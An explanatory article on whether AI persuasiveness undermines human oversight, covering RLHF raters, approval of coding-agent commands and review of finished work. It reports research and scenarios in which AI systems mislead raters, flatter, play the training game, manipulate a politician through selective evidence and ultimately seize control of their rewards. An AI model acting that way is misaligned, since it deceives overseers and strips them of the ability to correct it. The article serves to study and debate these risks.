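# Growing AI persuasiveness and oversight that relies on human judgment

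## How human judgment is used to train and check AI, and how persuasion is measured

Judgment-based oversight is any method of training or checking an artificial intelligence (AI) system that depends on a person deciding whether its output or action is good. Most research on it concerns large language models, programs trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, which developers then turn into assistants and agents. The overseer is the person whose approval, rating or review counts, such as a contractor paid to compare two chatbot answers or a programmer who decides whether an AI agent may run a command. Developers treat the overseer's approval as evidence that the work is right. That evidence is weaker if a system can win approval for work that is wrong, and persuasion is one way it could do so.

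### Preference ratings and RLHF

Developers use preference ratings during post-training, the stage that shapes a model's behavior after it has learned to predict text. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model toward outputs that a second model predicts people will prefer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook still being revised in September 2026, breaks the method into three steps.

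Developers begin by training the raw model on examples of questions with good answers, because a model fresh from text prediction tends to continue a question instead of answering it. Then come the human choices. A rater sees one prompt with two candidate answers and picks the better one. From many thousands of such choices the developer fits a reward model, a model that predicts a human response (here, a preference) and so can score outputs. It is usually a language model with a small added component that gives each answer a single number, r. A formula known as the Bradley-Terry model converts two of these scores into the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B:

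P(A over B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The predicted probability that a rater prefers one answer to another depends only on the gap between their scores. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible, by minimizing −log P(chosen over rejected) averaged over all the comparisons. For a single comparison, this penalty is 0.31 if the chosen answer leads by 1 and 1.31 if it trails by 1, so the correction to the reward model is larger when it trails.

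In the last step, the language model answers a new set of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a learning algorithm changes the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely, after which the cycle repeats. No person reads these answers, because the reward model replaces the human raters. Lambert reports that InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the pattern, used 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and 31,000 for this last step.

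A plain comparison records which answer the rater picked but not why, so the reward model receives the same data whether the rater chose an answer for being correct or for sounding confident. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, separate three quantities: whether an output is correct, whether a person with limited time rates it as correct, and what score the automatic stand-in for that person gives it. Training aims to raise the score, which can carry the same weaknesses as human judgment. Wen and colleagues cite earlier research in which people took shortcuts and approved flawed answers that were assertive, flattering or merely long. In their own experiments, approval of wrong answers rose after RLHF. Lambert writes more generally that the reward is at best a proxy for what developers want, and that they have to restrain the training to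 stop the model from exploiting it.

Much of current training does not rely on people to judge answers. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program that compares a mathematical answer with the known one, or runs code against unit tests, which are small checks with known inputs and outputs. Usually, a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model that helped to popularize the method in 2025, went through a large RLVR run and then a final stage that combined verifiable rewards with preference reward models.

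AI graders now do much of the comparing as well. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic uses for its Claude models, a language model decides which of two answers better fits a written principle, and its choices replace human ones. Other developers have AI graders apply a rubric, a list of criteria written for a single prompt, to tasks such as scientific explanation where no program can check the answer. Lambert estimates that a single human preference costs a dollar or more in 2026, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while an AI judgment costs less than a cent. He still thinks that AI feedback will never fully replace human data, and he describes research in which people judge the hardest cases and machines judge the rest. His rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy with little bias, while AI labels are consistent but biased in ways that can spread through the whole data set.

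Some parts of the training process are more exposed to persuasion than others. An argument cannot change the result of a unit test, although people still choose the tests. Human errors may reach AI graders indirectly, because people write the graders' principles and often their rubrics, and most capable models have been trained on human preferences. Human ratings matter most directly for tone, helpfulness and other qualities that have no answer key.

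### Approving actions and reviewing finished work

An AI agent is a model that acts through software tools, for instance by editing files or running programs. With agents, the overseer judges an action before the agent takes it. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, a March 2026 announcement about the company's coding agent, describes the default at that time, in which the agent asked the user to approve every file write and shell command.

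Users may not exercise much judgment when they approve a coding agent's actions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the whole plans the agent showed them. Most of the prompts were probably harmless, so the 97% alone is weak evidence of poor judgment. Anthropic also commissioned a controlled test in which 1,053 paid testers worked through a coding session and researchers replaced one prompt with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among testers who had already seen 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

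This is a company's study of its own product, and the testers were not risking their own code. Nobody argued for the dangerous command, so the study shows habit and inattention, not persuasion. It is still a useful baseline because it shows that overseers can approve bad actions in large numbers without being persuaded. Anthropic has since begun to move command review to the classifier, which became the default for new sessions on several of its plans starting August 14, 2026, but it still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. If other developers do the same, people will spend less time reviewing single commands and more time reviewing plans and explanations, which are written in prose and leave more room for argument.

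Overseers also review finished work. A programmer reads code before adding it to a product, a scientist checks an analysis, and a safety team weighs evidence, some of it possibly produced by an AI system, that a new model is fit to release. Reviewers can rarely redo the whole job, so they rely on samples and signs of quality. Wen and colleagues found that experienced programmers judging short programs wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average. The benchmark that supplied the problems has an average of 34 tests per problem, so a program can pass a reviewer's few tests and still fail many of the others.

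### Persuasion, manipulation and flattery

Researchers use "persuasion" more broadly than people do in everyday speech. In *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, a review of persuasion and deception by language models, Jones and Bergen (2024) define it as influencing someone through their thinking or decision-making in a way they could in principle resist, which excludes coercion. Rational persuasion openly uses reason, evidence and sound argument, and leaves the person able to say how and why their mind changed. Manipulation covertly exploits weaknesses in how people decide, and deception is manipulation that plants a false belief.

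The difference between giving reasons and manipulating matters in practice to an overseer. Suppose an AI system has written a program that a reviewer must approve or reject. If the system points to a test the reviewer can run, it is giving a reason, and if the program is sound, being persuaded is the right outcome. A confident summary that leaves out the one failing test is manipulation, even if every sentence in it is true. Jones and Bergen concede that there may be no clear line between the two, and they give the selective use of facts as an example of a case in between.

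Flattery, which the technical literature usually calls sycophancy, consists of praise or agreement with what a person already thinks. It differs from persuasion because it can win a good rating without changing the rater's mind about the question. Flattery can also serve manipulation, when praise makes a reviewer less careful. An experiment that records only changes of opinion will miss much flattery.

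These definitions do not require deciding whether an AI system has intentions. Training can reward misleading output even if no developer asks for it. Jones and Bergen look at behavior and call deception strategic when it varies with rewards or instructions.

### How a persuasion experiment works

Most measurements of AI persuasion come from experiments on political opinion with very similar designs. In the first study of *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), each participant read one of ten statements about British policy and rated their agreement from 0 to 100. The software then randomly assigned the participant to a text conversation with an AI or human persuader. Afterward, the participant rated the same statement again. A control group chatted with an AI model about a neutral, non-political topic.

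Random assignment makes the groups alike on average before the conversation, so a difference afterward is unlikely to come from who was in each group. The control group is needed because people change their answers somewhat when they see a question twice, even if nothing has tried to persuade them. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) defines the effect as the average final opinion in the persuaded group minus the average in the control group. If the persuaded group ends at 58 and the control group at 50 (invented figures), the persuasive impact is 8 percentage points. Because this is an average, it could mean that everyone moved by 8 points or that one person in ten moved by 80.

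*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* reports that a conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o model moved people's opinions 2.94 points further than a fixed message written by the same model, an advantage of 41%. This implies that the message moved opinions by about 7 points and the conversation by about 10. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect of the GPT-4o conversations remained.

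The comparison group and the format both affect what a persuasion result means. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compared chatbots with human advocates on the issue of college tuition for illegal immigrants. The chatbots held interactive conversations, while the human advocates appeared in videos of 30 to 60 seconds, so a difference in persuasion could come from the persuader, the format, or both. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* allows a cleaner comparison because its human persuaders also held live conversations.

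Participants also give up nothing when they report agreement by moving a slider. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) measures behavior, such as signing a real petition, again against a control group that chatted about neutral subjects like recycling. Here, an effect of one percentage point means that one more person in a hundred signs, which is a different unit from a point on the agreement scale. The AI in this study had instructions to persuade people without revealing that aim, so the persuasion was partly covert even where its facts were accurate.

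### The false approval rate

Persuasive impact measures how much people change their views. It cannot show whether those changes are toward error, because most of the political questions in these experiments have no established correct answer. Assessing oversight requires a second measure, the false approval rate, which is the share of wrong outputs that an overseer accepts as right. Wen and colleagues call this the false positive rate. To measure it, a researcher must know the right answers from a source the overseer cannot see, such as a full set of tests or the verdict of readers with unlimited time.

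An example with hypothetical numbers shows why the rate matters. An AI system produces 100 outputs, of which 70 are right, and the overseer accepts 90% of the right ones.

| | False approval rate 30% | False approval rate 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs approved | 63 | 63 |
| Wrong outputs approved | 9 | 15 |
| All outputs approved | 72 | 78 |
| Share of approved outputs that are wrong | 12.5% | 19.2% |

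The work in the second column is no better, but the overseer approves more of it. A developer who tracked only the approval rate would see an improvement from 72% to 78%.

The result also depends on how often the system is right. If the false approval rate rises to 50% while the share of correct outputs rises from 70% to 85%, only 8.9% of approved outputs are wrong, a smaller share than at the start. More capable systems may be both more convincing, which raises that share, and more often correct, which lowers it. A lower average error rate is little reassurance where a single bad approval could do great harm, or where the system's errors are all biased in the same direction.

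Measured false approval rates vary widely with the task. The testers in the Anthropic study let through 86.4% of the dangerous commands. Wen and colleagues found that programmers with ten minutes per program accepted 29.6% of the wrong programs from a model that had not yet been through RLHF, and that readers with three minutes per question accepted between 41% and 47% of wrong answers about a long text. Overseers in all of these settings could do much worse, or somewhat better with improved tools such as debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a judge. Researchers disagree about whether AI systems' growing persuasiveness will raise the false approval rate and, if so, whether the rise will stop.

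## The case that growing persuasiveness will erode oversight by humans

Overseers cannot see the quality of a piece of work directly, so they approve it if it looks right, based on the work itself, some account of it and the results of whatever checks they had time for. Their approval therefore depends on both how good the work is and how convincing it looks. A developer who trains a model on approval, or who generates several outputs and keeps the one that gets the most approval, rewards both.

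The worry concerns work that is hard to check, where looking right may be easier than being right. When checks are easy to run, being right is often the easiest way to look right. A program that must pass a thorough set of tests, for example, more or less has to work. The AI researcher Beth Barnes gave one reason for the worry in *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021). A developer who wants a persuasive model only has to ask raters whether it changed their minds, while one who wants correct explanations needs experts in the subject to check them. Barnes calculated that $100 million, spent at $20 an hour, would buy 30 million ten-minute conversations after which people report their opinions. One reader replied that the difference in difficulty is greatest in philosophy, where raters can report a change of mind just as easily but nobody has a good account of what makes an explanation correct.

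Experiments on political conversation give this some support. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and listeners' impression that the persuader had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were also associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones. The listeners were online survey participants in conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes, so a specialist reviewing code or data might do much better.

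The argument also holds that more capable models have more ways to look right. A weak model can be assertive or long-winded, but a stronger one can also anticipate a particular reviewer's objections and present only the examples that hold up. Barnes imagined assistants that predict their users well and use that knowledge mainly to tell them what they want to hear, so that AI systems understand far more than people can get them to explain.

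More capable models are also correct more often, so oversight gets worse only if models' ability to look right on hard-to-check work grows faster than both their ability to do that work and overseers' ability to check it. Much of the disagreement is about how these growth rates compare.

Overseers could give bad approvals in two different ways. Training and selection may favor convincing errors even when no system is trying to mislead anyone. Or a misaligned system, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, may persuade its overseers to make a decision that serves those aims. Better checking of samples would help a good deal against accidental errors, but less against a system that can predict which samples people will check.

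### Convincing errors that no system intends

The AI researcher Paul Christiano illustrates the selection problem with a voter named Bob. Someone who wants to convince Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob find out whether he should vote for Alice is harder, because no quick result shows whether the help succeeded. Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, so Christiano expects it to widen the gap between goals people can measure quickly and goals they cannot. People would notice some failures and improve the measures, but the repairs would eventually become too complicated for unaided human reasoning. People might never all agree that something has gone wrong, because looking prosperous is easy to measure and the systems would be pursuing it. Christiano nevertheless thought it more likely than not that people would solve the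 problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

Barnes applied the same reasoning to products. If a company improves an assistant using simple customer feedback, the assistant will tend to repeat what users already believe. On contested topics, she expected users to rate most highly the answers that gave strong arguments for their own position and weak versions of opposing arguments. Similarly, a reviewer who suspects that a bug lies in one part of a program might be given a strong argument for looking there.

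*Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* gives the most detailed account of why approval might go wrong. In it, Cotra compares the human trainer to an eight-year-old who has inherited a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it. The applicants include Saints, who want to help; Sycophants, who will do whatever pleases the child in the short term; and Schemers, who want the company for their own purposes. The child can ask applicants to explain their strategies, but can't tell a good strategy from one that only sounds good. If the child hires the applicant whose decisions are most like the child's own, the company will be run with a child's judgment. Judging applicants by their results in a trial period doesn't solve the problem either, because an applicant can make the results look good until the trial ends.

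Cotra's Sycophants have approval as their goal, but the selection argument does not require a model to have that goal. Cotra describes a neural network that learns to recognize an invented category of object from examples that are all red and the same shape. The examples do not show whether shape or color defines the category, and researchers have found that networks usually classify by color where people would use shape. Approval data can be ambiguous in the same way. If raters reward answers that are both correct and convincing, a model may learn to produce either property, and the difference appears only on questions where the more convincing answer is not the correct one.

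Optimists and pessimists disagree about which pattern of behavior a model will learn in training. Cotra writes that optimists tend to think answering honestly is the simpler pattern, so a model rewarded for honesty on questions people can check will probably stay honest on questions they cannot. Pessimists think such honesty is unusual among the patterns that score well. Correcting mistakes afterward may not resolve the disagreement. If a financial model puts customers into a Ponzi scheme because the returns look excellent, its developers will eventually find out and penalize it, and the penalty could teach it either to avoid fraud or to hide fraud better. Cotra argues that if the model were sufficiently skilled, the developers could not easily tell which it had learned.

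People already act on convincing errors that nobody intended. A commenter on the early 2026 LessWrong forum post *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* pointed to an English police force that barred Israeli fans from a soccer match. The force's decision cited evidence that an AI system had made up, including an earlier visit by the team that never took place. The case shows that fabricated evidence can pass official review, but not how often this happens.

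### A simple model of selection on approval

The selection argument has a mathematical form. Give each output a true quality T and a persuasiveness P, which here means how much better it looks than its quality warrants, and let approval be their sum, A = T + P. Measure everything from the average, so that a typical output has a quality, a persuasiveness and an approval of zero. Assume also that T and P are independent and that each follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. The expected quality of an output with approval a is then

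E(T | A = a) = a × var(T) / (var(T) + var(P))

where var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. The fraction is the share of above-average approval that reflects quality. Persuasiveness accounts for the rest. With the standard deviation of T fixed at 1, the share depends only on how much persuasiveness varies from one output to the next.

| Standard deviation of P | Share of approval that reflects quality | Approval of the top-rated output out of 100 | Quality of that output | False approval rate |
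|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80% | 2.80 | 2.24 | 15% |
| 1 | 50% | 3.55 | 1.77 | 25% |
| 2 | 20% | 5.61 | 1.12 | 35% |

The third and fourth columns give the average result for a developer who generates 100 outputs and keeps the one with the highest approval. From the top row to the bottom, the approval of the chosen output doubles and its quality halves. In the last column, an output counts as wrong if its quality is below average, and the overseer accepts it if its approval is above average. The false approval rate is arctan(sd(P)/sd(T))/π, where sd is the standard deviation. It approaches 50%, the rate of a coin toss, as the variation in persuasiveness grows relative to the variation in quality.

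However, quality rises with approval even in the bottom row. An output picked at random has an expected quality of 0 and the winner has 1.12, so a developer still does better by using approval than by ignoring it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes the general problem of relying on a metric so heavily that further optimization becomes "ineffective or harmful". In this model, selecting on approval becomes less effective but never harmful.

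For approval to point the wrong way, better-looking work must be systematically worse. If T and P have a correlation ρ, expected quality falls as approval rises only when

ρ < −sd(T) / sd(P)

In this model, selection on approval makes work worse than no selection only if persuasiveness varies more than quality does and there is a substantial trade-off between them. When the standard deviation of P is 2, the correlation between the two has to be below −0.5. When the standard deviation is 1 or less, the correlation would have to be below −1, which is impossible.

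### How far the model's assumptions hold

It is doubtful that quality and persuasiveness are independent, and the correlation could be negative or positive. A model that can write only so much, or reason for only so long, may give up some correctness to improve the presentation. An honest account of an uncertain result also contains doubts that make it less appealing. But correct work survives more of a reviewer's questions, so quality and persuasiveness may rise together. With a correlation of +0.5 and a standard deviation of 2 for P, the share of approval that reflects quality is 29%, compared with 20% if the two are independent. They are also hard to measure separately. Jones and Bergen leave the question of whether researchers can reliably tell rational persuasion from manipulation to future experiments.

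The assumption of normal distributions matters because it makes extreme persuasiveness very rare. Suppose that the standard deviation of P is only 0.5, the mildest case in the table, but that one output in a thousand contains a trick that adds 10 to its approval regardless of its quality, perhaps by exploiting a blind spot that all the raters share. Among outputs with an approval of 3, nearly all are ordinary, and their expected quality is 2.4. Among outputs with an approval of 10, nearly all contain the trick, and their expected quality is 0, the same as a random output. Very high approval is then no longer evidence of quality, even though quality and persuasiveness are independent, so the correlation condition above holds only for normal distributions. Conversely, if quality has rare extremes and persuasiveness does not, very high approval is unusually good evidence of quality. Which case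 is closer to real review depends on how often training finds tricks that work on most people.

The model also assumes that the overseer does not adapt. Suppose that every output becomes equally more convincing, so that the average of P rises by 1 and its spread stays the same. The ranking of outputs does not change, so comparisons of two answers, as used in RLHF, do not change either. Decisions to approve or reject single outputs do get worse if the overseer keeps the old standard. In the middle row of the table, their false approval rate would rise from 25% to 58%. Raising the standard by the same amount would return the rate to 25%.

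If all AI outputs become more persuasive by the same amount, overseers who know this can correct for it, at least in principle. They cannot correct in this way if persuasiveness comes to vary more between outputs, because they do not know which outputs won approval by being persuasive. This limits what persuasion experiments can show about training. Most of them report an average shift in opinion, but the harm to preference ratings depends on how much persuasiveness varies among the answers that raters compare.

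### Deliberate persuasion by a misaligned system

In the model, some outputs look better than they are by chance. A system that plans how to bring about a particular decision could instead be most persuasive when its proposal is bad, a trade-off that selection alone need not produce. It would not have to do this often. If it gave honest advice 999 times and misled its overseer once, the correlation between quality and persuasiveness over all 1,000 cases would barely change, and the record of past approvals would look excellent.

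Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022) describes how ordinary training might produce such a system. She imagines a company that trains a model called Alex on many kinds of tasks, using human ratings and other measures of performance. Alex becomes a skilled planner and comes to understand how its training works, including the psychology of its raters. Because the raters make systematic errors, they sometimes rate deceit higher than honesty. Alex therefore gets the most reward by always appearing safe and deceiving only when doing so increases its reward, which Cotra calls "playing the training game".

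While people remain in control, this strategy does limited damage. Alex flatters its raters, exaggerates how well it did and passes every safety test. The danger grows after Magma puts many copies of Alex to work on research that people can no longer follow in detail. Whether Alex is pursuing reward or something else, taking control of its own rewards may then serve it better than continuing to please people. If Magma catches an attempt and penalizes it, Cotra expects that Alex would probably learn to be patient.

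Cotra concludes that an AI takeover is more likely than not, but only under three assumptions: companies race to build the most powerful models they can, this kind of training is enough to produce systems that can do frontier science, and companies take only basic precautions against a takeover. She considers the second plausible and adopts the other two to show what would happen without further safeguards, not because she believes them. Since 2022, programs have taken over much of the checking that people used to do. That removes some opportunities for deceit, but Cotra's scenario already included other measures of performance, and it requires only that raters be wrong on some tasks.

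Optimists and pessimists also disagree about the scenario itself. Cotra reports in her earlier essay that optimists often doubt such models will have long-term goals at all, and think Saints, Sycophants and Schemers is too human a way to describe them. Optimists also hope to use AI systems against each other, for example by rewarding one model for exposing another's deceit. That could work well against models that pursue approval, since exposing a rival earns approval. Pessimists reply that models with hidden aims do not value approval for its own sake and may gain more by cooperating with each other.

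*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* illustrates how the persuading would happen with a hypothetical politician whose AI assistant is trying to turn her against a longtime adviser. Months earlier, she ignored its warning about an infrastructure bill, and her state spent $40 million on emergency repairs. Now the assistant tells her that the adviser is undermining her. Her chief of staff has noticed that the adviser is often absent, a think tank's charts show that his advice was poor, and letters from voters also count against him, but AI systems produced or shaped much of this evidence. When she asks for the case in his defense, the assistant gives her the weakest version of it. To her, the claim looks no different from the many surprising things the assistant has been right about.

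According to the post, an overseer in this position has more reason to trust the system than a customer has to trust a salesman, because trusting it has worked well so far and colleagues who trust it work faster than those who stop to check. The system may not need to lie, because it can draw attention to some evidence and leave out the rest. It has to succeed only now and then, on decisions that matter, while the people have to stay alert all the time. The post suggests that such a system would probably persuade most people of something slightly crazy, but probably couldn't convince them that 1 + 1 = 3.

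The post answers three objections. The first is that governments will adopt AI slowly. The post replies that adoption is already under way, and cites the US defense secretary's announcement in January 2026 that the Grok model would join Google's AI on the Pentagon's network. The second is that people resist beliefs they have reason to reject, but the post argues that the rewards for trusting a useful assistant do not depend on what it says. The third is that someone will expose the lie. The post replies that the same assistant often summarizes the news, documents and messages through which a correction would arrive, and that people have a poor record of giving up false beliefs shared by those they trust.

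All of this assumes that AI systems can outperform people at every job that can be done remotely and are already trying to persuade people of falsehoods. The post does not argue that training will produce such systems, so it depends on essays like Cotra's for that step. It suggests several defenses, including limits on the memory that copies of one system share, ways for rival systems to report each other's lies, and outside tests of truthfulness, but concludes that none of them clearly solves the problem.

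One commenter expected such systems to have roughly as much influence as human technical advisers. The post's author replied that the systems might not need great persuasive skill, because they would persuade mainly through earned trust and control over what people see. The commenter answered that the post's argument then hardly depends on persuasive skill, and that the danger is better described as the temptation to defer to a competent system. If trust matters more than skill, experiments in which strangers chat about politics for 15 minutes measure only a small part of this danger. A system with an unremarkable score in those experiments could still win approval for a bad decision after a year of good advice.

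*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, whose contributors include staff of the UK AI Security Institute, warns that misaligned systems could use persuasion to influence important decisions, including the judgments of the people who audit them. It cites research papers on deception and debate for this claim, which its own experiments did not test. It also lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* among those who have warned that systems more persuasive than human experts could be highly disruptive. The disruption it describes mostly concerns political campaigns, lobbying, disinformation and scams, where the people being persuaded are voters and customers.

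Persuasion might become a problem before other dangerous abilities do. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in 2023 that he expected superhuman persuasion "well before" superhuman general intelligence. Barnes had argued in 2021 that training an AI to carry out plans over months is much harder than training it to persuade, because a persuasive conversation lasts only minutes or hours and gives quick feedback. She used the term highly competent persuasion for an AI that half of people would come to trust above other sources, even after a warning that it might be lying. But in estimates she called "very made-up", she put only a 15% chance on this arriving at least a year before systems capable of such long-range planning.

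Barnes also estimated that persuasion, taken as a separate threat, was perhaps a tenth as large as the threat from the standard scenarios in which developers lose control of misaligned systems. She added that the two overlap, and that it might be equally reasonable to expect society-wide persuasion to play a significant part in a quarter of those scenarios. She expected almost all of them to involve some deception, and saw the difficulty of training an AI to be honest with its own developers as a key part of the problem.

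## The case that persuasion has limits and overseers can resist it

Many sceptics accept that AI systems can change opinions in experiments, but doubt that this gives the systems much power over what people believe or approve. Some of their reasons come from measurements, such as diminishing returns to model size and effects that fade over months. Other reasons come from how people respond to persuaders in general. Most of that evidence comes from politics, and an overseer's job differs from a voter's.

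### Wariness toward distrusted sources

In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues that people must have evolved ways to filter what others tell them. If they believed whatever they heard, speakers would exploit them until they were better off not listening, yet people still rely heavily on what others say. They compare a claim with what they already believe, weigh the reasons for it, and consider whether the speaker is competent and shares their interests. He thinks people more often reject good information than accept bad information, and that propaganda works mainly when it tells people what they were already inclined to believe.

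A reviewer who knows that developers trained a system to win approval has a reason to discount its assurances, much as a buyer discounts a car dealer's. If AI systems became notorious for making convincing errors, reviewers would trust them less, and persuasiveness would lose some of its advantage.

The filters people use to judge claims depend on cues, and a useful AI system supplies good ones. Mercier argues that people have reason to trust a source that has usually been right and has no obvious interest in misleading them. An assistant that has given good advice for a year fits that description even when its next answer is wrong. The other filters weaken when a reviewer knows too little about a subject to find a false claim implausible.

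General distrust also does little to separate good work from bad. If an overseer would normally approve 63 of 70 right outputs and 9 of 30 wrong ones, distrust might make them reject a third of those they would have approved, right and wrong alike. They would then approve 42 right outputs and 6 wrong ones, and the share of approved work that is wrong would still be 12.5%. They would stop 3 errors but reject 21 more good outputs, which is worthwhile only if approving a wrong output does more than seven times as much harm as rejecting a good one. To do better, the overseer needs some sign of which outputs are wrong.

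### The small effects of political advertising

Coppock, Hill and Vavreck ran 59 randomized experiments during the 2016 US presidential campaign, testing 49 political advertisements on about 34,000 people (*The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context, message, sender, or receiver*, 2020). On average, an advertisement moved a candidate's favorability by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. A small average could hide large effects in some cases, so they compared Democrats with Republicans and independents, attacks with promotions, and battleground states with the rest of the country. The effects were similarly small in all of these groups.

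A five-point scale covers a range of four points, so 0.05 points is a little over 1% of the range. The AI conversations in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* moved opinions by about 10% of the range, roughly eight times as much. That comparison overstates the AI systems' advantage, because voters in 2016 already knew the candidates well, while participants in the AI study may have thought little about many of the policies they discussed.

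Experiments on elections are a fairer comparison. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) describes a 2025 *Nature* study in which people in the United States, Canada and Poland talked to an AI that supported one of the leading candidates in an election. The conversations changed their preferences more than traditional video advertisements do. So advertising is weak partly because its messages are short and one-way, and its weakness is poor evidence about a system that can answer objections.

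The advertising results support the idea that settled opinions are hard to change. This helps overseers less than it helps voters, because a reviewer usually has no prior opinion about whether a new analysis is correct. Overseers should be harder to persuade on questions they settled beforehand, such as whether an AI agent may ever change its own permissions.

### The limit on attention

Simon, an Oxford researcher who studies the effects of AI on society, accepts the experimental results but doubts that they will matter as much as some people claim. He thinks getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. Researchers pay participants to talk to a chatbot, whereas a campaign has to compete with everything else a voter could be doing.

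He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs between $48 and $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning, once the cost of reaching people is included. This saving of 25% to 52% would be useful to a campaign, but it is modest for a technology that makes arguments almost free to produce, which suggests that producing arguments was never the main expense.

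An overseer, however, is paid to read what the AI writes. In this respect, a persuasion experiment is more like a review than an election, and the difficulty of getting people's attention limits persuasion less in a review than in an election.

For reviewers, a shortage of attention may make matters worse, because a request that an overseer barely reads may still get approved, whereas a message that a voter ignores has no effect. Anthropic's testers were much less likely to refuse the dangerous command once they had seen 50 or more prompts. Scarce attention would favor safety only if organizations rejected by default anything that nobody had examined. They could do that for a few high-stakes actions, but hardly for every edit to a file.

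### The comparison with human advisers

Decision makers already rely on experts who know more than they do and are often biased. A commenter on *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* compares AI systems with technical advisers and observes that these advisers exaggerate the threats their own field studies and bring political leanings to their work. Politicians trust some of them too much and others too little. This causes problems but has not destroyed democracies, and the commenter expects AI persuasion to cause problems of about the same size. The commenter, who claims only low confidence, also doubts that developers will let their models answer without restriction on the biggest questions, such as whether the models are misaligned.

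The comparison holds only if decision makers can still understand the issues, with help from advisers who argue against each other, and if the simple default choices, such as doing nothing, are not catastrophic.

Cody Rushing, who wrote the post, replied that human advisers have done limited damage for reasons that may not apply to AI. A human adviser has trouble influencing many decision makers at once, and the decision makers still do nearly all the thinking about whether the advice is true, what the adviser stands to gain, and what opponents would say. Rushing expects an AI system to combine the roles of trusted adviser and chief assistant, and so to take over much of that thinking. The two disagreed partly because the commenter had been picturing less capable systems. The commenter accepted that people would be tempted to defer to the kind Rushing described.

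How well the comparison holds depends on what makes human advisers manageable, which is partly that their biases become known. A minister who has seen ten projects overrun an agency's cost estimates by about 30% can add 30% to the eleventh estimate. This works even when the adviser knows far more than the minister, as long as the results eventually come in. It fails if nobody ever learns the right answer, or if the adviser is biased only on rare and important questions. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman signed in November 2026, argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Such limits might keep the gap in knowledge within a range that human institutions have some experience with, but they have not yet been put into practice.

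Human advisers also cover only their own field. If one model advises every department, its errors appear everywhere at once, and no department's results look unusual next to the others. But working on every case also makes an AI adviser easier to study than a person. An overseer can ask many fresh copies the same question, reword it, hide which answer would be welcome, and see whether the advice changes. The post adds that once someone in government notices a lie, the developer can try to retrain the model to stop telling it.

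Finally, a decision maker can usually get a second opinion. Its value depends on whether the advisers make the same mistakes. Suppose that each of n advisers makes errors with variance σ², and that the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. The error in their average opinion then has variance

σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

Averaging the advice of ten advisers whose errors are independent reduces the typical error (the square root of the variance) by 68% compared with a single adviser. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the reduction is only 9%, and an unlimited number of advisers would raise it to only 11%. The errors of copies of one model could easily be that correlated. Models from rival developers should differ more, though probably less than human experts from different professions, because developers train them on much of the same text and in similar ways.

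Rival AI systems help only if the decision maker can tell which one is right. The post warns that a person who watches two systems disagree might ignore the dispute or fall under the other system's influence.

The adviser comparison is therefore most reassuring where an AI system is one of several sources and people can observe the results of its advice, as is the case for much of the work that reviewers do today. The comparison is least reassuring for one-off decisions about AI development, where the only competent second opinion may come from a similar model.

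### What overseers can do that study participants cannot

An overseer should be harder to mislead than a participant in a persuasion experiment, who chats with an AI for a few minutes and then reports an opinion on a slider. The overseer knows that the task is to judge, and can take hours, run tests, consult colleagues or decline to hear the AI's arguments. Experiments on reviewers who could do their own research measure part of this benefit, but they can only score reviewers on questions with known answers. They can't directly measure how well reviewers judge work that nobody can check, such as a long-range plan, a philosophical argument, or a claim that a future model will be safe.

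Tests are least informative in those cases, but overseers can still use some indirect ones. They can try the system on old problems with known outcomes, plant errors to see whether it reports them, or verify a small part of a larger job. Good results are reassuring only if the system behaves the same way on the parts that nobody can check, and Cotra's optimists and pessimists disagree about whether it would.

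Extra time also helps overseers less with a strategy memo than with a program, because they can run more tests on the program but may only be able to reread the memo. Rereading can reveal contradictions and missing steps, but not a false premise that fits everything else in the memo.

Knowing that their job is to judge still helps overseers, but perhaps not much by itself. Most of Anthropic's testers approved the dangerous command even though they were prompted to make a decision. A professional with a reputation at stake would probably be more careful.

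Colleagues remain useful if they are independent. They need to form an opinion before hearing the first reviewer's view or the AI's argument, and they should not all consult the same assistant. A second reviewer who starts by asking that assistant for a summary adds very little.

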